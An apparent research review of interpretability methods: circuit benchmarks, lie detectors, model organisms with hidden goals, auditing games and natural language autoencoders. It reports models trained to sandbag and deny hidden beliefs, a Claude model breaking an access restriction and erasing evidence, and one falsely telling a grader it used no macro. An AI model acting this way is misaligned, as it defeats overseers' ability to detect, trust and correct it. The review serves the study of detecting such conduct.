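The labels are easier to guess than they look, since an agent that called everything a "mapper" would be right 44% of the time. The three larger models usually proposed roles that fitted their observations. They failed more often when testing those roles, because the experiment didn't cover the whole claim or the code crashed. Only 52% of GPT-5.4's code runs succeeded.

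An agent could also do fairly well without testing anything. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, Gemini still described 69% of tasks correctly. They gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without prescribing a procedure. It intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four others it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. It described the whole task correctly as often as the structured agent did (77%), though it was worse at labelling and describing components.

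This is a problem for a benchmark of mechanisms. When the planted program is the natural way to do a task, an agent can guess it from the inputs and outputs, much as method E would.

The researchers also tried the agent on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained model. Claude described eight of the ten components correctly and the other two partly. Gemini, which had the best descriptions on the planted circuits, got only one fully right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that accompanied the answer for one that caused it. One circuit is a small sample, but the reversal is a reason not to assume that success on planted circuits carries over to trained models.

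### Several circuits for one behaviour

A planted test has one correct answer, while the circuits found in ordinary models depend much more on how researchers look for them. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), two attribution methods applied to the same task found circuits whose components overlapped by only 0.23 (intersection over union). Circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

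Even the rule for breaking ties between attention heads can affect how similar two circuits look. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained networks to predict steps in simple proofs and compared circuits from different networks. The circuits seemed to share many heads when the software broke ties in a fixed order, but far fewer when it broke them at random. If 50 heads tie for ten places in each of two unrelated networks, a program that always takes the first ten on the list will select the same heads in both, while random choices would share only two on average.

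Some of Sheng and Fu's findings are more robust. They identified components that appeared in circuits for proofs combining several rules but not in the circuits for the individual rules. In one network, ablating these components reduced accuracy on the combined proofs but had little effect on accuracy on the simple ones. Sheng and Fu conclude that a claim about a circuit should state how the researchers extracted it and compared it with others.

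A single task can also involve several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for different versions of the same task, such as differently worded indirect-object sentences. The circuits worked on each other's versions in only 43 of 136 pairs.

The strongest evidence that one behaviour can have several explanations comes from networks small enough to search completely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tried every possible circuit and found 85 that each gave the right answer every time on their own. On average, each circuit could be read as a sequence of logical steps in about 536 ways. The number of explanations grew with the size of the network but fell when the network had to learn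 several logical functions at once, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. A large language model has far more components but also far more to do, so we can't predict from these results how many explanations one of its behaviours will have.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found one circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, yet each chose the right name every time when all other edges were set to zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model has many valid mechanisms for one task, and they criticise the assumption in planted benchmarks that only one is correct.

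Their results may not show that GPT-2 normally uses both circuits. When they removed the first circuit and left everything else running, including most of the second circuit's edges, the model produced the right name only 46% of the time, about chance. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off. The second possibility would be an extreme case of the problem Geng and colleagues describe, in which a circuit scores well because it suits the conditions of the test.

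Alternatives may also be more common when a model's confidence in its answer is low. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in ordinary language models. More than one subset often worked when confidence was low, but this was less common when it was high.

### Programs that people would write

The main objection to planted circuits is that they implement the kind of program a person would write. This objection still applies to InterpBench, although language models generated most of its programs. GPT-4 produced 26 of them, and 59 came from TracrBench, which was also generated with language models. Those models learned to program largely from human code, and RASP was designed to be readable. The tasks include counting, sorting and spotting spam words, and each step has a clear purpose.

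Trained networks can be much less tidy than circuits designed by people. A programmer writing an addition program would be unlikely to propose Llama's circles or the pizza algorithm. A method that looks for a few components with one clear role each could therefore pass every test on planted circuits and still miss mechanisms like these.

The objection is weaker against methods that only locate circuits. ACDC and EAP measure the effects of edges and don't use information about what a programmer would consider natural. Gupta and colleagues also assigned each planted attention head to a randomly chosen head in the same layer, so its position within the layer is unpredictable. But the circuits are still small, and strict training removes the overlapping or backup mechanisms that a real model might have. The objection applies more strongly to one of Tan and colleagues' new methods, because it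 learns from 25 planted circuits what a circuit looks like and then searches for similar ones.

Methods that explain components are more vulnerable. A language model trained on a lot of code can base its explanations on how people usually count or sort, and Claude Code's results suggest how much it can explain this way without any experiments.

Defenders of these tests can reply that a known answer is better than none. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find these simple circuits won't give faithful results on large models. Their argument is mostly right, but EAP's trouble with small gradients shows that a method can also fail because of a quirk of planted networks.

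Researchers don't have to plant the circuits an analyst would expect. For example, they could train two networks to do month calculations, one by moving around a circle of 12 months and the other by ordinary addition, as Llama does. The outputs would be identical, so an agent that guessed only from examples of inputs and outputs would have to give the same explanation for both and would be wrong about at least one. Such pairs would still contain only mechanisms that someone had thought of, but they would expose a method that never looks inside the network.

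### Letting training choose the mechanism

A fairer test would also include mechanisms that nobody designed. Researchers could assemble RASP instructions at random, discard programs that do nothing interesting and plant the rest. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, took a step in this direction by generating a large collection of programs and training a model to recover each one from its compiled weights. The model reproduced over 30% of the programs exactly, and over 70% of its answers computed the right function, so many of the functionally correct answers differed from the planted program. This was an easy case because the weights came straight from the compiler. Even random programs could contain only steps that RASP can express.

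Training can also produce the program. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes work by Friedman and colleagues, who restricted a transformer so that they could convert it into a readable program after ordinary training. No person chose the algorithm, but the restrictions ruled out any that people couldn't read.

Lindner and colleagues came across a less controlled example when they tried to make compiled networks more realistic. They trained a number-sorting network to work with fewer dimensions, while keeping most of its weights fixed and rewarding it for matching the original at every layer. The smaller network sorted almost perfectly, but its activity no longer matched the original closely. The original program represented each number's target position as a separate category, while the trained version seemed to represent it as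 a quantity on a single scale. Training had departed from the human design despite the tight restrictions, and they could see the change because they knew every other part of the network.

Tiny networks such as those of Méloux and colleagues avoid human design almost entirely, since the mechanism comes from training and researchers can check every candidate circuit. But dozens of circuits then count as correct instead of one. A benchmark built this way could give credit for any of them, then use further interventions to separate those that only reproduce the network's outputs from those that also predict how it behaves when its components change.

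## What follows for detecting lies and hidden goals

To build or test a lie detector, researchers need an answer key, just as they do for circuit-finding methods. The key consists of some answers from a language model that they know are lies and others that they know are honest. Their expectations can influence the results through the examples of lying they train the detector on, the names they give to the features it reads, and the model organism they test it on. Any of these choices can make a detector look reliable because it catches the lies its developers had in mind.

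In June 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published a large test of lie detectors, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026). The paper defines a lie as a false statement that the model making it believes to be false. Researchers can't observe a model's belief directly, so they have to infer it from what the model writes or does elsewhere.

### The lies a detector learns from

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors:

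- The Apollo probe, from earlier work, reads a model's internal activity. Researchers train it on statements of simple facts, some preceded by an instruction to be honest and others by an instruction to deceive.
- The Did-You-Lie probe is their own. They asked a model which country a famous city is in, after telling it to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then insist. They then asked whether it had lied, and trained the probe on the activity at its "yes" or "no".
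- The Unrelated Questions classifier uses no internal activity. It asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the suspected lie and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the answers.
- The judge is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the conversation and the model's written reasoning and rates from 0 to 10 how confident it is that the model lied. A rating of 8 or more counts as a lie.

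The first three learned from models that had been told to say something false, mostly about simple facts. The Apollo probe's examples also stop five words before the end of each statement, so the probe may learn to recognise the instruction as much as the lie.

The researchers gave 31 models one of 64 prompts encouraging lying or one of 64 encouraging honesty, then asked them trivia questions. The models had between 2 billion and a trillion weights. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71. This is encouraging, but the lies closely resembled the detectors' training examples. A model that had acquired a hidden goal in training would lie without being instructed to, and about itself rather than trivia.

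### Whether the model organisms were lying

Researchers use model organisms to imitate that case, but a model organism that says false things may not be lying. Suppose researchers train a model to say that the sky is green. The model might still represent that claim as false, it might now represent it as true, or it might have learned to produce "green" after questions about the sky without representing the claim as either. Only the first would be a lie. A detector that doesn't flag the other two is correct, but the researchers will score it as wrong because they labeled the statement a lie.

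Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. For three families, the developers had checked only that the models behaved as intended. One of these families was trained to underperform on tests, and its developers wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". In other families, the model gave hints about a secret word that never appeared in its training data, but it could have learned which hints to give without representing the word.

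The best case was a model trained to assume that its user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. If it made that assumption, it should use feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French. On new questions of this kind, an earlier version of the model still assumed that the user was a man 23% of the time.

The researchers therefore trained 13 organisms of their own from two versions of Qwen, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The hidden behaviours included inventing citations about AI safety, doing badly on maths questions in English, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. For each behaviour, they wrote a prompt describing it, collected the model's responses, had another model make small corrections, and trained Qwen on the corrected responses without the prompt. They discarded any response whose reasoning did not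 clearly show the hidden belief.

The finished organisms reasoned openly about what they were hiding, then denied it in their answers. One wrote in its reasoning that the user was female and that it should deny knowing this, then answered that it had no information about the user's gender. The beliefs also carried over to unfamiliar tasks. The gender organisms used the trained gender in 60% of new cases with the older Qwen model and 78% with the newer one, and on 94% of new maths questions, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming.

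These are the median results for the three detectors that do not read the model's reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so random guessing gives 0.50. AUROC measures how well a detector's scores rank lies above honest answers.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained organisms |
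|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, as its AUROC of 0.75 shows, even though its balanced accuracy fell to 0.52, close to chance. The researchers had set its threshold so that only 1% of ordinary replies would trigger it. If it caught 5% of the lies and cleared 99% of the honest answers, its balanced accuracy would be 0.52. Part of the drop therefore comes from a threshold that no longer suited the scores. An auditor would have the same problem, though, because nobody can reset a threshold without examples of the lies they are looking for.

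A further test separated the effect of training from the effect of an unfamiliar kind of lie. The researchers gave untrained Qwen models the original prompts about the user's gender, which made them behave like the gender organisms. The Apollo probe and Unrelated Questions still scored close to chance, which suggests that they had learned something specific to lies about facts. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so its later drop probably came from the organisms' training. Training probes on more varied examples is an obvious remedy, but the one broader training set the researchers tried slightly lowered the Apollo probe's median accuracy, from 0.84 to 0.81.

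### Why the judge did so well

The judge still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained organisms. Cooney and colleagues warn that this is partly an artefact of how they chose the organisms. They kept only responses whose written reasoning revealed the hidden belief, and the judge reads that reasoning.

Suppose a model lies 100 times, and in 60 of those cases its reasoning reveals what it believes. The judge catches 90% of those 60 lies and 10% of the other 40, which is 54 + 4 = 58 of the 100. Researchers who can verify the model's belief only by reading its reasoning will keep just the 60 revealing cases and report that the judge catches 90% of lies. These figures are invented, and nobody knows what share of lies a model's reasoning would really reveal.

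A radiologist's outline favours some saliency methods in the same way. But Cooney and colleagues had a good reason for their filter, because without it they would have had no evidence that the organisms were lying.

The researchers describe the problem as circular, because showing that a model holds a belief contrary to what it says is itself a kind of lie detection. A test set can therefore include only lies that some method can already expose. Testers could reduce the judge's advantage by verifying beliefs in one way and testing detectors in another. For example, they could use the French translations to establish that a model assumes its user is a woman, then show the judge the model's direct denial without its reasoning. But the researchers note that a belief that is easy to verify in one way may also be easier to detect in others, which would make any verified test set too easy.

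They separate two hopes for lie detectors. The strong hope is that detectors will support claims such as "there is at most a 5% chance that this model believes it has goal G". They conclude that current methods are far from this. The weak hope is that detectors will be one useful tool among several, even if they respond to something that only correlates with lying. The weak hope remains plausible, and an auditor who only wants to find a harmful goal may not need to know what the model believes about it.

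### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden flaw and another team tries to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), this one motive produced dozens of odd behaviours, such as adding chocolate to every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. The auditors had to find the motive behind these behaviours.

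Three of four teams succeeded. Anthropic later noted that the interpretability tools had helped by letting auditors trace the behaviour to the training data that caused it. In a real audit, such data might be extremely rare, or no specific data might be responsible.

Human teams can investigate a model only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests or opposition to AI regulation. The researchers instilled each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and then trained the models in two ways not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run,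 and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. Text completion has the model continue plain text outside the chat format, the user-message method has it write what the user might say next, and prefilling has the auditor write the first words of the model's answer. On their own, these methods did no better than ordinary chat, with success rates of about 35%, but they helped when another language model generated many varied prompts for them.

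Tools that read or change internal activity helped on some models and hurt on others. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by about 3.5 percentage points. Nobody knows which of these models most resembles a future system with a goal of its own, so Sheshadri and colleagues advise testing tools on all of them.

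Human expectations about misbehaviour may explain some of the failures. Petri's standard scenarios mostly give a model chances to commit serious sabotage. When the agent had Petri's summaries, it often investigated self-preservation, which it almost never did without them. It also probed the model itself about a third as often. It identified the models that withhold information to protect animals in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 of 64 using chat alone. Petri did help with models that defer to users even when the users are wrong (41 runs against 17), so the scenarios redirected the agent's attention in a way that was sometimes useful.

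Honesty steering adds a direction to the model's activity that should make the model more honest. The steered models often confessed to misalignment they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. Auditors hope to hear a confession, so getting one is weak evidence that the tool has worked. The steering was somewhat like method E here, because it produced the expected answer regardless of the model's real flaw.

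### Features with no common theme

Feature names affected AuditBench through its sparse autoencoder tool. The researchers ran 50 general questions through each model and recorded the 50 strongest features at every token. This gave far too much output for the agent to read, so they had a language model score each token on whether its features shared a theme, and discarded low-scoring tokens as probable noise.

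This filter makes the tool usable, and it helped in some cases. For one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With the autoencoder, it saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about them, and succeeded in 8. But two prompting methods succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model, and the autoencoder gave little benefit overall.

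The filter also selects for what a language model can summarise, much as the automated interpretability score does. If a hidden goal left traces at tokens whose features had nothing obvious in common, the agent would never see them. AuditBench can't measure how much this matters, because each of its 14 behaviours has a one-sentence description in English and the agent succeeds by matching it.

Even well-named features don't always lead an agent to the hidden behavior. On models that cheat at programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests, the autoencoder found features for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. It had relevant evidence but no hypothesis to explain it, like the engineers who had saliency maps but didn't know which shortcut to look for.

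### Turning activity into English

Newer methods describe a model's activity in sentences instead of using a dictionary of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) discusses two kinds. One is the Activation Oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity, such as what its instructions were. Researchers can train it only on questions whose answers they already know, so they have to hope its answers to other questions are also true.

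A natural language autoencoder needs no such answers. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activity *h* at one token and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and produces an estimate *ĥ* of the original activity. Training rewards both for making the estimate accurate. The usual score is

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − average *h*‖²)

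The score is 0.7 if the reconstructor has a squared error of 3 and always guessing the average activity gives a squared error of 10. The versions for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

People may mistake plausibility for faithfulness because the verbaliser's paragraphs read like a report of what the model was thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the reconstruction score doesn't require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the model's activity. The English is fluent because they first trained the verbaliser on summaries written by Claude and then penalised it for moving too far from that style, so its fluency is no evidence that what it writes is true.

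Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can identify a pattern of activity without describing it correctly. Suppose a model has a certain pattern of activity whenever a prompt is laid out like an exam, and the verbaliser always describes that pattern as "the model suspects that this is a test". The reconstructor would learn to rebuild the pattern from those words, so the reconstruction score would be high even if the model represented only the layout and suspected nothing.

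Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a private code between the two copies by paraphrasing the verbaliser's text, shuffling its paragraphs and translating it into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

They also checked claims about the text the model had been reading, because these can be compared with the original, and found that many were false. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were right more often than those that appeared once. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging individual claims. These results suggest how to read the output, but they don't show that claims about the model's reasoning are equally accurate.

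Interventions come closer to testing that. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet that it would normally end with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the verbaliser's text, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activity. The poem then ended on the new rhyme about half the time. In another test, the model's instructions hinted that even numbers would earn a reward, and it gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the text made it give odd numbers much more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the altered activity affected the choice, but argue that it could be a record of the instructions instead of a belief about reward.

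The same disagreement affects the best-known finding, that Claude often registers that it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic reports signs of this in 16% of coding tests that check for destructive actions and 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The signs became rarer when researchers made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that activity representing an artificial prompt or a benchmark's format would change in the same way. Auditors may not need to settle this if they only want to know whether a model can tell tests from real use, but they do need to settle it before making claims about what the model believes.

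### Do the descriptions help auditors?

Anthropic ran the auditing game again on the model that puts chocolate in recipes, this time using an AI auditor without access to the data that had made the model misaligned. The auditor found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with natural language autoencoders and in under 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. It still failed at least 85% of the time, but the improvement is good evidence that the autoencoders' descriptions contain useful leads, because the researchers knew the motive and could check the auditor's answers.

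Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built further tests with checkable answers. In one, Qwen3-8B had to identify when a book was written or a writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it did better when given descriptions of its own activity than when given the text itself. The descriptions can therefore reveal information that the model doesn't report when asked. But the verbaliser is a complete language model, so it may have worked out some of the answers itself.

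Another test measured whether the verbaliser's text could reveal why a model had made a mistake. The researchers gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square marking the right answer, then one with the square on a wrong answer. If Qwen answered wrongly, they removed the misleading square and checked whether the answer changed. A judge then had to tell from the verbaliser's text whether the square had caused the mistake. Scores stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of the researchers' improvements to the method helped. The researchers suggest that the activity may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. This is a serious gap for auditors, because the purpose of an audit is often to find the cause of a false answer.

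More training also made some other scores worse while reconstruction kept improving. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, similarly reports that explanations became more useful for predicting behaviour but contained more unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly level for the Claude models, so the increase Chen reports may depend on the model or the training procedure.

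Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims by having a judge reward true statements and penalise false ones at the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the text became vague and hedged. The judge could check only statements that the original text confirmed or contradicted. An explanation that gets those right will look more trustworthy, but nobody has checked whether its statements about the model's reasoning are also right more often.

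### What laboratories now rely on

Laboratories already use these methods before they release models. Bazzani and Mossing describe an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that broke through a restriction on its access and removed the evidence. The verbaliser's text described this removal as an attempt to avoid detection. Anthropic says it reads such text for themes rather than single claims, and tries to confirm findings by independent methods before fully trusting them. In one case, the text suggested that Claude took certain English-speaking users to be Russian, and the researchers then found faulty training data that explained this.

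In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks' mechanisms, a year after Google DeepMind announced its own shift to more pragmatic work. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its aims include detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

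One reason is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge in the British study relied on written reasoning. If models write down less of what they compute, the judge's score of 0.82 will become a worse guide to how well such judges work, and laboratories will depend more on probes and descriptions of activity, which are harder to check.

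### Does a lie have to use human concepts?

There is a good argument that familiar concepts should work in the special case of lie detection, because a lie is aimed at a person. To reliably convince a doctor that a scan is clear when it isn't, a model has to use words the doctor will understand and keep track of what is true, what the doctor knows and what the doctor will believe. These are human concepts, and models are trained on a great deal of human writing about deception. A model that ignored its listener's concepts would usually be caught, whereas a chess program could win with concepts that no player has.

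Cooney and colleagues give a related reason to look for beliefs. A model that pursued a dangerous goal over many separate conversations might need to be aware of the goal in each one, or it would act inconsistently and give itself away. The partial success of the Did-You-Lie probe also fits the argument. The probe learned from lies about which country a city is in, but it had some ability to detect lies about citations and users' gender.

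A model can tell a lie in familiar words while computing it in an unfamiliar way. Llama, for example, answers questions about months with the names of months, but does the addition on the circular representations it uses for numbers. A model could likewise deny having a goal in plain English without any internal step that corresponds to "I am about to say something false". Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that has a misaligned goal but isn't aware enough of it to report it even when honest. Even a perfect lie detector would not reveal that goal, because the model would not be lying when it denied having it.

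A model may also try to deceive an automatic grader rather than a person. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, and added a line to its code stating that it had used none. The verbaliser's text described this as a way to mislead a grader. People can easily follow that trick, but an automatic grader could also be deceived by a pattern that no person would notice or have a word for, as long as the grader responds to it.

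Detecting a lie about a hidden goal is different from identifying the goal. Before the auditing game, few people would have listed "exploit the biases of reward models" as a motive for putting chocolate in recipes, although it is easy to understand once explained. Other goals might have no short description at all. A lie detector could still help with these, because it might flag the answer "I have no hidden goals" even if no one knew what the goal was. That would work only if the model itself represented the goal as something the question covered.

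The probes' sharp drop in performance on trained organisms shows that a detector can learn from people's examples of lying, do well on similar examples, and still miss most of what it was built to find. It doesn't establish that the organisms' lies use unfamiliar concepts, because the probes read one layer, their thresholds were badly placed, and some of the answers marked as lies may not have been lies.

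An audit that finds nothing is therefore weaker evidence than its success rate suggests. Suppose 20 of 100 models have a hidden goal, and auditors could think of only ten of those goals. The audit finds 58% of those ten (the success rate of AuditBench's best tool), misses the other ten, and raises no false alarms. It would clear about 94 models, of which about 14 still have a hidden goal, so a clean result would lower the chance of a hidden goal from 20% to about 15%. Even if the audit found all ten goals that auditors could think of, the chance would still be 10 in 90, or 11%. To lower it further, auditors would have to look for any activity that changes what the model does, including activity they can't name, and treat whatever remains unexplained as a finding instead of noise.
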